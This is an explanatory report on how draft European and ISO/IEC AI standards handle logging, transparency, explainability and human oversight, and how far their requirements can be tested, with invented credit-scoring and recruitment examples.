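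The paper also acknowledges that, for many AI systems, nobody can offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. It proposes relying instead on tests, statistics and an assurance case, which is a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence. Its transparency proposals are mostly for documents and functions: technical documentation in a fixed format, short public summaries, and interfaces where operators can inspect the main variables and override the output. These would make systems much easier to compare, but the paper does not propose a test of whether the operator understands what the interface shows.

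### One standard for every sector, or one for each?

A horizontal standard applies to AI systems in all sectors, whereas a sectoral standard covers one field, such as recruitment or radiology. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards cannot set meaningful performance thresholds. In their example, a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose patients. The harm also depends on how people use the output, which a horizontal standard cannot anticipate for every workplace.

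Robustness, the ability to keep performing when conditions change, has the same problem. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. Both systems detect disease with the same broad type of neural network:

- One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers were worried about deliberate manipulation, so they tested it against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths.
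- The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers were worried about differences between patient populations, so they trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American ones.

A developer who borrowed the other team's test would have learned little about the most important danger. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that horizontal requirements alone may be so general that they encourage superficial compliance. The comparison is persuasive about the choice of test but weaker as an argument against horizontal standards. Both studies used the same statistic for how well the classifier separates sick from healthy cases, and compared it before and after the change in conditions. A general standard could have specified both the statistic and the comparison.

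Transparency also depends on context. A recruiter comparing 200 scores needs to know whether the difference between 71 and 74 is meaningful, while a radiologist may need to know which part of a scan triggered the alert. A single reading test would not suit both of them well.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend layered standards, as do Tamponi and colleagues. The horizontal standard would describe how to run a test, and a sectoral standard would set the conditions and the pass mark. For example, a general transparency standard could specify how to select participants and calculate the interval, while a recruitment standard could set the pass mark at 80% and a radiology standard at perhaps 95%. Tamponi and colleagues would add a public collection of recommended methods, which the standards bodies could update faster than the standards themselves.

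The Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of horizontal standards, with sectoral requirements only where necessary. In its brief, it accepts that standards may not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and says they should instead require providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective. For human oversight, it expects "verifiable outcomes" and tests that involve people where required. For transparency, it asks for information that is "understandable for its intended audience" but does not mention testing the information with that audience.

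Letting providers set their own thresholds has practical advantages. Committees would need years to write a standard for every use in Annex III, and a company that sells one tool in several sectors could have to follow a different standard in each. But this approach is hard to reconcile with CEN/CENELEC's checklist, which gives a standard that "allows users of a document to decide on the specification" as an example of what drafters should avoid. If a clause required providers to choose a threshold and meet it, a provider could choose 20%.

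Drafters could avoid both problems for now by specifying the test and requiring providers to publish the result, without setting a pass mark. Article 13 does roughly this for accuracy. An employer could then compare a CV tool whose output 92% of recruiters interpreted correctly with one whose output only 71% did, and the sectoral committee would have test results to use when it eventually set a pass mark.

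### The case for and against process requirements

Process requirements solve problems that a single test cannot, although they have a poor reputation among people who want measurable standards. A test result describes one version of a system on one day, while a duty to monitor and retest the system continues through every update. A process can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, a provider that has to watch recruiters at work may discover that they read each score correctly but interview only the top ten applicants, without opening the other CVs.

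Process requirements are also less likely to become outdated or to reward providers for training systems to pass the test. Tamponi and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks (shared tests for comparing systems) can become obsolete within months. Where nobody knows the right threshold, a process may be the only responsible option. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could then require providers to release a system in stages and monitor it for early signs of harm.

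The objection to process requirements is that a provider can follow the process faithfully and still sell a tool that recruiters misunderstand. If a helmet standard only told manufacturers to consider head injuries, carry out suitable drop tests and document what they learned, both excellent and dangerous helmets could conform, and buyers could not tell them apart. To guard against a similar problem, in which a well-run company makes a bad product, the ISO guide forbids product standards to make conformity depend on a quality management standard.

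For transparency, the objection is strongest where a usable test already exists or would be easy to devise. Asking 60 recruiters what a score means is straightforward, so a standard that only required the provider to "consider the needs of users" would be hard to defend. The objection is much weaker for the internal mechanism, where an arbitrary pass mark could give false confidence.

A process requirement can also specify a required result. For the CV tool, a clause could require the provider to repeat the reading test whenever it changes the score or the display, and to hold back the new version until the lower end of the interval reaches 80%.

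## What do the draft European standards on logging, transparency and human oversight require?

If a European standard ever includes a reading test like the one for the CV tool, it will probably be prEN 18229, the draft *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft now has three parts, covering logging (Part 1), transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (Part 3). Parts 1 and 3 went to enquiry in 2026. Part 2 matters most for Article 13, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had gone to enquiry.

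### How one draft became three

JTC 21 has changed what the part numbers of prEN 18229 mean, so older documents about it can be misleading. In November 2024 the committee sent national experts a working draft of a single standard and gave them four weeks to comment, according to a contributor's report in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

By January 2026 the project had two parts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists logging, transparency and human oversight together as Part 1 in its references, and accuracy and robustness as Part 2. The human oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), also cites the combined Part 1. JTC 21 then split Part 1 in stages. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a record from Serbia's standards body, ISS, still grouped transparency and human oversight as Part 3. By July, Portail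 Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed all three parts under their current titles.

| Part | Title in January 2026 | Title in July 2026 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Enquiry, 28 May to 20 August 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | In development, no confirmed enquiry |
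| 3 | None listed | Human oversight | Enquiry, with German comments until 7 October 2026 |

The new division follows the European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022), in which record-keeping, transparency and human oversight were already separate areas.

The May 2026 draft on risk management, prEN 18228, still refers to "Part 1: Logging, transparency and human oversight" for some of its requirements, although two of those subjects have moved elsewhere. The page headers in the Part 1 draft also show the wrong number, prEN 18226-1. These errors are easy to correct, but they suggest that JTC 21 prepared the texts in a hurry.

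Part 1 may be ready only shortly before providers need it. CEN's catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, five months after the end of the technical boards' target period for the standards. If the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will gain a presumption of conformity around the end of August 2027. Part 3 is about two months behind, so at the same pace the Commission would cite it about a month before the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

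### What Part 1 requires of logs

The Act lists the events that a system must log only for remote biometric identification. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a paper on tracing the decisions of AI agents, calls the delegation to standards "circular in content". The Act leaves the specification to the standard, and the Commission's request for the standard refers back to the Act. JTC 21 therefore has to supply the missing detail.

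CEN's enquiry draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines an event as a change of state or of a particular set of circumstances. An expected change that doesn't occur also counts. For example, if a loan officer has to confirm every rejection within a day, a missing confirmation is an event. Including these missed changes is useful because failures of human oversight are often failures to act.

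Clause 5.1 gives examples of events, including changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, use of computing power, security status and data quality. The draft introduces them with "can", so they are possibilities rather than a minimum list. None concerns the computation inside the model. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, an earlier draft distinguished internal changes from external ones, such as new users or a new environment. Clause 5.1 does not include new users in its examples, although they could still fall under "a particular set of circumstances".

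Clause 5.2.1 contains the first binding requirement, that the system "shall" have the technical capability to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An inspector can check this by using the system and looking for new log entries. The logs must also enable the three purposes in Article 12 and the special requirements for remote biometric identification, so the clause adds little to the Act.

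According to the introduction to Part 1, clause 5.5 links events to the purposes of logging and sets requirements for determining "exactly which events are logged". This wording suggests a method for choosing events more than a fixed list, although *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents page from Germany's standards body, DIN, also lists a table summarising the events to log.

Part 1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970, a separate international standard on AI system logging. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

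For biometric systems, the Act requires logs to record the start and end of each use. Part 1 of the draft makes this duty more precise by defining "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing biometric identification. A camera system that compares faces with a watchlist for 30 days without a break would therefore log one start time and one end time. Engineers can implement this without guessing, but an investigator would learn little from those two timestamps alone about what happened on a particular day.

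### Traceability as reconstruction

Article 12 does not define traceability, and EN 18286 defines it only as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. Part 1 adds a note that, for Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if the provider or an authority can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

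Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant in March and the applicant complains in July. Good logs would let the authority establish that version 4.2 of the scoring system produced the score, that the provider had assessed that version, and that the bank was using it for consumer loans as intended. If the bank had instead been using the system to screen job applicants, the authority should be able to see that in the logs.

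The note comes close to describing a test. A laboratory could give an investigator the logs of 100 decisions, ten of them made by an unauthorised version of the system, without saying which ten. The logs would pass if the investigator found all ten and flagged none of the others. This would be a result requirement with a method and an acceptance criterion. But the note doesn't require such a test, and the draft's definition doesn't specify how many decisions an investigator must be able to reconstruct.

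Traceability in this sense also does not explain the output. The logs might prove that version 4.2 gave the applicant a score of 31 without showing why. If they preserved the full input, the model version and the random seed, an investigator could look for the reason by rerunning the decision and changing one item at a time to see how it affected the score. The clauses about individual events determine whether Part 1 requires logs detailed enough for this.

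*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act defines an AI system in the singular, so a model combined with several tools counts as one system with one provider and one deployer. A lending agent might use one service to fetch an applicant's credit history and another to calculate affordability. If the logs covered only the language model, an investigator could not tell whether a wrong decision came from the model or from outdated credit data.

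The same paper cites Article 73(6), which obliges a provider to investigate a reported serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Detailed logs make the investigation easier, but only if the provider recorded the right events before the incident.

### Traceability levels and retention

Clause 5.2.2 requires the provider to determine the right level of traceability by comparing the hazardous situations it has identified with a table that attaches extra requirements to certain characteristics. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm.

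The first characteristic is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs at least until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The remaining rows are in the paid text of the draft.

Article 19 of the Act already requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but that can be too short when harm is irreversible. If a radiology system misses a tumour and doctors discover the mistake two years later, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months cannot reconstruct what the system did. The draft's rule would require the logs to be kept longer.

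The rule is more demanding than a fixed six months and harder to check. One provider of a radiology system might estimate that doctors discover most missed tumours within one year, while the provider of a similar system estimates five, and each would set its retention period accordingly. An inspector can easily verify that each provider keeps its logs for the period it chose, but needs medical evidence to judge whether that period is long enough. Part 1 is worded too generally to supply that evidence. A sectoral standard for radiology could set a number of years.

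Keeping logs longer also increases the privacy risk for the people recorded in them. Part 1 defines de-identification as a process that removes the link between identifying attributes and a person. De-identified logs are safer to keep, but nobody can use an entry to establish what happened to a patient without connecting it to that patient. A workable rule would have to specify who can restore the link and when.

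### The provider's own risk assessment

The extra requirements in the table depend on which hazardous situations the provider has identified. A provider that overlooks one may not have to meet the stricter logging requirements that go with it. Much of Part 1 therefore depends on the quality of the provider's risk assessment, which prEN 18228 covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates risks, reduces them where necessary, and monitors whether the controls work. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury. Under the definition that Part 1 takes from this draft, this interference can be intangible and counts even if the person never notices it. A provider therefore cannot dismiss unfair loan rejections just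 because few applicants complain.

The provider must also set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two providers worry that loan officers will misread their systems' scores and reject creditworthy applicants. One accepts this for at most 1 in 1,000 such applicants, and the other for at most 1 in 50. If banks use each system on 100,000 creditworthy applicants, the first criterion permits up to 100 wrongful rejections from misread scores and the second up to 2,000. Both criteria are objective in that an assessor can check whether the provider has met them, so both providers could conform to the draft unless something else in it rules out the weaker criterion.

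This approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which requires objective criteria without setting the acceptable level of risk. prEN 18228 borrows some of its vocabulary. Writing the criterion down in a dated record makes it harder for a provider to relax it after a bad test result.

The draft's one possible check on weak criteria is its requirement that providers take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. If most credit-scoring companies kept wrongful rejections below 1 in 1,000, an authority could argue that 1 in 50 was no longer acceptable. But the authority would need comparable figures from several companies, which they can produce only if they measure misreading in the same way.

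The draft's terms allow for measurement but do not ensure it. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that specified requirements have been met, and the evidence can come from a test, an inspection or a review of documents. A provider can therefore verify its oversight measures without testing them with people. According to the draft's notes, testing under real-world conditions can include usability studies. A provider could run the reading test for loan officers as part of such a study, but the note does not require it.

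### What Part 3 covers

Human oversight was one of the three subjects in the old Part 1. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026) listed topics from that combined draft: the link with risk management, technical measures in the system, measures left to the deployer, biometric identification, and the information in the instructions for use. VDE describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system. This would bring prEN 18228 into Part 3 as well, and the provider would decide how much risk may remain once a human oversees the system.

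The British draft of the separate Part 3, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 30 July, and DIN published the German edition on 7 August. DIN sells it from €105.20 but provides the contents page free. The headings show which subjects Part 3 covers and in what order, but determining what a provider must do requires the full text.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A bank, for example, reviews retrospectively when it checks a sample of last month's rejected applications. It relies on alerts when the system flags an unusual application for an officer to examine, and it monitors continuously when someone watches the system while it runs. The draft may define the categories more narrowly than these examples suggest.

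The category a provider uses affects what the overseer needs to understand. An overseer reviewing last month's cases has time to read an explanation, compare similar applications and ask a colleague, but one responding to an alert about a robot-assisted operation may have seconds. Part 3 has separate headings for reaction time, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A strong clause on reaction time would require the provider to measure how quickly trained overseers respond correctly, rather than just write down an estimate.

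The clause on "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" has two subclauses, one on supporting the people who oversee the system and one on training material for them. Its heading closely follows Article 14, which mentions interpretation tools as one way to help overseers. Part 3 could therefore affect how providers explain outputs even before Part 2 is ready.

How much effect a requirement has depends on its verb and object. To take two invented examples, "The provider shall supply training material" would be a document requirement, while "Trained overseers shall interpret at least 90% of the test outputs correctly" would be a result requirement. Both would fit under the published heading.

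The functions for intervening in the system fall under four headings: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. The first three come from Article 14, which doesn't define them. For example, a loan officer disregards a score by deciding from the application alone. The officer overrides an automatic rejection by replacing it with an approval, and reverses a rejection that has already taken effect by, for instance, restoring a cancelled loan offer.

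Functions like these are relatively easy to test. An assessor can trigger a rejection, override it, and check that the system carries out the officer's decision and not its own. Reversal is harder to test because the output may already have spread to other systems. If the bank has passed the rejection to a credit agency, changing the entry in its own database is not enough. A good test would check every system that received the output, and a good requirement would set a time limit for correcting it.

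Such controls are useful only if the overseer can tell when to use them. An officer who wrongly trusts a score of 31 has no reason to press the override button, even if the button works. The clauses on interpretation and automation bias therefore matter more than the easily tested functions.

### The test for automation bias

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias (overtrust in AI outputs), but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that it remains difficult to define when they recognise it, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough. Part 3 covers awareness of the bias and testing for it under separate headings. The distinction matters because an officer can answer every question about automation bias correctly in training and still approve whatever the system recommends.

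A behavioural test would measure decisions. In an invented example, 40 loan officers judge 20 applications with the system's scores, five of which are deliberately wrong. Another 40 officers judge the same applications without scores. If the officers without scores make the wrong decision 20% of the time on the five applications with wrong scores, and those with scores do so 45% of the time, the wrong scores have raised the error rate on those applications by 25 percentage points.

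The test also needs the other 15 applications, because without them a provider could pass by teaching officers to distrust every score, which would make the system useless. The test should therefore also require that correct scores do not make decisions worse. The standard would still have to specify the largest acceptable increase in errors and how wrong the manipulated scores are, since most people will notice an absurd one.

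Judging by DIN's contents page, the test clause in Part 3 has little room to specify participants, tasks, scoring and a pass mark. The clauses on automation bias and on interpreting outputs both start on page 21, so the test clause takes up less than a page, while the clauses on oversight of biometric identification run across three pages. Part 3 also has no separate annex for a longer protocol. Its only annex is Annex ZA, and its only table maps clauses to the Act. The test clause could still set a threshold or refer to a method in another standard.

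Even a detailed test would leave part of the problem with the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) study the Act's mention of automation bias. They criticise the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers, and find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. A provider might test officers who have 20 minutes for each application, while the bank that buys the system gives its own officers two minutes. The provider can state the tested conditions in the instructions for use, but it cannot control the bank's staffing. Retesting at the bank would give better evidence, but would be a noticeable expense for small deployers.

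People outside JTC 21 could comment on these choices during the enquiry. In the United Kingdom, they could read the draft and respond online through BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, which shows four comments. Other national bodies collected comments separately, so the total may be much larger, but four is few for a text that could determine what effective human oversight means for much of the market.

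### What is known about Part 2

No draft text of Part 2 is public. According to its published scope in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for the transparency of AI systems. The scopes of Parts 1 and 3 use almost the same sentence with a different subject, so the wording does not specify how a provider would show that deployers can interpret an output.

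The stage of Part 2 is also uncertain. Luxembourg's July data sheet lists it as under development, but it lists Parts 1 and 3 the same way, although Part 1 was already in enquiry. The German and British bodies published enquiry drafts of Part 3 that summer, and no enquiry draft of Part 2 is publicly known. Part 2 would have had to enter enquiry by early September 2026 for the Commission to cite it by December 2027, if it followed Part 1's timetable of a year from enquiry to publication and three more months until citation. At the faster pace of EN 18286, it would have until mid-December 2026. After that, it would probably need the shortcut that skips the formal vote.

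Under the Commission's request, Part 2 must cover at least every element of Article 13, including both the interpretation of outputs and the instructions for use.

StandICT.eu's entry for Part 2 lists Piercosma Bisconti, a chair, among its "involved fellows". In their paper on European AI standards, Bisconti and Galisai argue that transparency requirements should produce user notices, system cards (short, structured descriptions of an AI system) and logs with specific fields and controlled vocabularies (fixed lists of permitted terms).

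For credit scoring, one field might state whether the output is a probability, a ranking or a category. A bank could then use software to compare the cards of 30 products and find every one whose scores are probabilities. This would improve on instructions that each company writes in its own style, and it would be easy to verify that all the fields are filled in. But a loan officer could still misread a correctly labelled probability. The card format is also the paper's own proposal, so JTC 21 may have chosen something else.

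### Which requirements can an assessor test?

The table below classifies the drafts' main provisions as document, process, function or result requirements. It leaves the classification open where only a provision's heading is freely available.

| Draft provision | Kind of requirement | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, clause 5.2.1: record events automatically | Function | None in the clause | The capability is present or absent |
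| Part 1, clause 5.2.1: enable four uses of the logs | Function | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Part 1, clause 5.2.2: determine the level of traceability | Process | Comparison with the table of traceability levels | Depends on the hazards the provider identifies under prEN 18228 |
| Part 1, traceability levels: keep logs where harm is irreversible | Function | None in the table entry | Until someone can identify and attribute the harm |
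| prEN 18228: set criteria for acceptable risk | Process | A risk management process | Set by the provider |
| Part 3: test for automation bias | Open | Open | Open |
| Part 3: interpretation of outputs and tools | Open | Open | Open |
| Part 3: disregard, override and reverse | Open | Open | Open |
| Parts 1 and 3: technical documentation and instructions for use | Open | Open | Open |
| Part 2: all requirements | Open | Open | Open |

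None of the provisions whose wording is freely available combines a test method with a numerical pass mark. The requirement for automatic recording comes closest, since a system either has the capability or lacks it. The provider's own assessment determines how strict the requirements for traceability levels and risk criteria are. The documentation clauses may require only documents, or they may also require the provider to report measured results in them, which would be much more useful to an authority.

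The open rows include nearly everything that affects whether a person can interpret an output. Part 3 could still contain a strong test of automation bias or of overseers' understanding. If its clauses require only training material and a record that the provider considered the bias, two credit-scoring companies could both conform even if one company's users understood its scores far better than the other's.

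## What do the ISO/IEC standards on transparency and explainability specify?

Part 2 of prEN 18229 is still unpublished, so the closest finished texts come from SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international AI standards. ISO/IEC 12792 lists the information an organisation can disclose about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes ways to explain a system's behaviour. JTC 21 can build on both, but neither sets a result that a product has to achieve.

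### How an international text becomes a European one

ISO and CEN have worked together under the Vienna Agreement since 1991. According to Smith, ISO takes the lead where experts already agree on a problem, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement. The agreements are meant to avoid duplicate work and keep standards consistent worldwide, according to an article in The European Files, a policy magazine.

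SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 12792 in collaboration with JTC 21. CEN approved it in August 2025, and the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), reproduces the international text unchanged. CEN can also adopt a standard long after its publication, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, which was published in December 2023 and became a European standard in March 2026.

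When CEN and CENELEC adopt an ISO/IEC standard, national bodies must withdraw any conflicting national standards, but providers do not gain a presumption of conformity. In *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which would therefore "gain the status of a harmonised European standard". They did adopt it, but adoption did not give it that status.

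The presumption of conformity depends on the Commission citing the standard, because adoption does not guarantee that a text satisfies the law. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could, in theory, adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

An international text can still acquire legal weight through a normative reference, which is a requirement in one standard that makes another indispensable. If Part 1 of prEN 18229 required log entries to follow the international logging standard, and the Commission cited Part 1, providers would have to follow the relevant clauses of the international standard to get the full benefit of the presumption. M/613 limits this route because a reference alone does not count as covering a legal requirement. Smith notes that normative references were deliberately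 left out of the draft of EN 18286 to give providers more freedom.

A provider can also use an international standard as ordinary evidence, but must then explain in its own documentation how the standard's requirements relate to the Act's.

### ISO/IEC 12792: what to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, or systematic classification, of information about AI systems. ISO (2025) sells the 45-page document for 181 Swiss francs. It groups the information into four levels:

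- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including workers and consumers.
- **System:** purposes, capabilities, limitations, inputs and outputs, performance, and how the company manages risk and quality.
- **Model:** the technology, how developers built the model, the data they used and how correct its results are.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, how people prepared them, and their biases and limitations.

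Different people need different parts of this information. A customer wants to know whether the system suits its situation, an auditor wants to know whether it meets the requirements, and a trade union may want to know how it affects the staff. The table below shows example entries for nine of the standard's elements, using an invented credit-scoring system.

| Level | Element | Sample entry | Who might use it |
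|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices | Loan officers see a score for every application. The bank does not use the scores to judge the officers. | Loan officers, trade unions |
| Context | Consumer needs | Applicants can ask the bank for the main reasons for a rejection. | Applicants |
| System | Precluded uses | Mortgages, business loans and recruitment | The bank's buyers |
| System | Expected inputs and outputs | 40 items from the application and credit file; a score from 0 to 100 | The bank's engineers |
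| System | Access to internal elements | Auditors can inspect the model at the provider's office. Banks cannot. | Auditors |
| Model | Type of technology | 400 decision trees whose results the system adds together | Auditors |
| Model | Functional correctness | In 81% of test pairs, a borrower who repaid scored higher than one who did not. | The bank's risk department |
| Dataset | Provenance | 600,000 loans from three Dutch banks, 2018–2023 | Authorities |
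| Dataset | Biases and limitations | The data leave out rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. | Authorities, consumer groups |

Even from this short sample, a bank that wants to score mortgages can see that it needs another product, and a Portuguese bank can ask whether Dutch data suit its customers. An assessor with the provider's test data could also check the 81% figure. The sample leaves out what a score of 31 means, but the provider could add this under "expected inputs and outputs".

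It is hard to see how a product could fail ISO/IEC 12792, because the freely available clauses contain no "shall" addressed to a product or its provider. Under clause 5.3, which covers all four levels, the elements "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". A provider may withhold source code because it is proprietary, or data labellers' pay for privacy reasons. It can also weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and decide how much transparency is appropriate. These exceptions are sensible, but together they let the provider make most of the decisions about what to disclose.

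The model level comes closest to covering the internal mechanism, since its stated focus is the "internal functioning of the system". Most of its headings, however, cover how developers built and run the model, such as the type of technology, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and the computing hardware. An auditor needs these facts before studying the mechanism, but they don't explain it, and an engineer could complete all these headings without knowing why the 400 trees gave one applicant a 31.

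The taxonomy is more helpful where several companies contribute to one system. In the standard's example, the developer of an open-source general-purpose model documents the model and its recommended uses. A company that builds the model into a product then refers to that documentation, describes the product and leaves out anything irrelevant to it. A provider of CV-screening software could reuse a language model developer's documentation in this way, but would inherit any gaps in it.

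In 2024, when the taxonomy was still a draft, the Joint Research Centre thought it could become a solid foundation for the European transparency standard if it covered everything the Act requires. European drafters would then add concrete requirements and the criteria that providers must meet. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, Serwano also describes the draft as a starting point rather than a detailed analysis.

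JTC 21 could easily add some of those requirements. For example, Part 2 could make an optional element mandatory with the clause "The provider shall list the precluded uses". But Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, and the taxonomy contains no test of this that JTC 21 could adopt.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254: how to explain

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). The term includes much of what others call interpretability. TS 6254 is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing, or when agreement on a full international standard is not yet possible but may be later.

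The document starts with what people want from an explanation. Developers need to know how the system works internally so they can find and fix faults. A judge who receives a risk score before a bail decision wants to know how far to rely on it in that case. A doctor may want help deciding whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis. A loan applicant may benefit most from hearing what they can change.

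These aims can conflict. TS 6254 accepts that an explanation for an end user can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. Suppose a system rejects an applicant mainly because of her postcode and partly because of her credit card debt. An explanation that mentions only the debt would give her something to act on, but it would mislead an authority investigating whether the system discriminates against certain neighbourhoods.

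Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, an explanation can express a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision. It can also express a justification, which is information that would have been sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, if a rejected applicant had missed four payments, and those would have been enough for a rejection, "four missed payments" would be a valid justification even if the system had ignored them. A European standard that borrowed this definition and required only "an explanation" would therefore allow one that does not reflect the system's actual basis for the decision. To prevent this, the standard would have to require the rationale.

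Most of the document is a catalogue of methods in four main families, with a short section on explaining data at the end. The examples in this table are invented.

| Family | How it works | Example for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical analysis | Study results on selected cases, or remove a part and see what changes | Compare error rates for applicants with and without a credit history |
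| Post hoc methods | Analyse a finished model, either for one decision or as a whole | Estimate how much each item raised or lowered one applicant's score |
| Inherently interpretable components | Build the model so that people can follow its decision process | Use a points table with ten factors |
| Architecture- and task-driven methods | Design the system or its task so that it also provides material for explanations | Have the system write a reason beside each score |

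TS 6254 also classifies explanations by properties such as the audience's expertise, completeness, depth and form. A provider can use these properties to narrow its choice of method. It might look for one that produces a short text about a single decision for busy loan officers, or a detailed account of the whole model for an auditor. But the document doesn't require any particular method, so a provider could cite the guidance even if it chose the cheapest method rather than the best.

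Some of the definitions could support a test. Behavioural accuracy, for instance, is how well the decisions an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. Suppose a provider explains that its system rejects anyone with two or more missed payments. An assessor could apply this rule to 1,000 past applications and find that it matches the system's decision in 930 of them, or 93%. TS 6254 is guidance, so it cannot make 93% a pass or a fail. Even a 100% match would not prove that the rule describes the system's internal mechanism, because a different calculation could produce the same decisions.

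A March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has an annex on concerns and limitations that would also be useful to anyone designing a test. It lists over-interpretation, confirmation bias, information overload and excessive persuasion. Excessive persuasion matters most for human oversight, because a convincing explanation may lead an officer to trust a wrong score. A laboratory testing for automation bias should therefore display the system's explanations during the test.

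As a guide to choosing explanation methods, TS 6254 can improve the choice but cannot ensure that the chosen method works in a particular product. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) therefore overstates what it can do by presenting it as a practical framework "ensuring decisions can be clearly and meaningfully explained" to the people affected.

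### Logging and human oversight

The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, does contain requirements. ISO's members voted on the draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The standard had reached the final draft stage by June, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. Its catalogue entry links it to the AI Act and to both of the Commission's requests.

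The November 2025 draft lists 14 items that the technical documentation "shall" cover where applicable, including the criteria for choosing which events to log, the accuracy of timestamps, and what the system does if the log memory overflows. An assessor can check the documentation against this list. Several items also require the provider to justify its choices, so the assessor can challenge a weak reason as well as a missing one.

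The draft also requires the provider to design the logging functions so that the logs accurately represent the selected events. To test this, an assessor could submit 20 faulty loan applications and look for 20 correct entries. However, the draft doesn't prescribe such a test, and the provider chooses which events to log based on risk. If the provider decided that faulty applications were irrelevant, the assessor might find no entries and still have to argue that the choice was wrong.

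The draft also mixes recommendations ("should") with requirements ("shall"). Log entries about events "should" have a timestamp, but the timestamp "shall" be as accurate as the type of event and the system's purpose require. Read alone, these sentences would allow a provider to omit timestamps, although the separate list of required information may make them mandatory.

Logs "can" include snapshots of the model's state, but the draft does not require them, so an assessor can expect evidence of what the system did but not necessarily of the computation behind it. The draft's introduction also states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to review the list of logged events after launch.

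ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, is less useful to an assessor. According to the scope published by ISO/IEC (2025), it provides guidance on human control and monitoring and extends an earlier specification, TS 8200. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. The standard was still under development in July 2026.

TS 8200 offers some precise vocabulary, which the logging draft borrows. One such term is "engagement of control", the process in which a person or another external agent takes over part of a system's controls. An assessor could use it to ask exactly when a loan officer took over from the scoring system, and whether the log recorded it. The Joint Research Centre notes that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, so ISO/IEC 42105 could not do so by itself.

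### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the Act's quality standard

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets many requirements for organisations rather than products. An assessor can check whether an organisation's top management has set an AI policy, and whether the organisation has criteria for acceptable risk and carries out internal audits. The organisation must also write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding controls.

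Independent bodies can certify companies to the standard, and BSI names KPMG Australia as a certified company. For a bank buying a credit-scoring system, a certificate is evidence that the provider manages its AI work in an organised way, but it does not establish that loan officers can interpret the scores.

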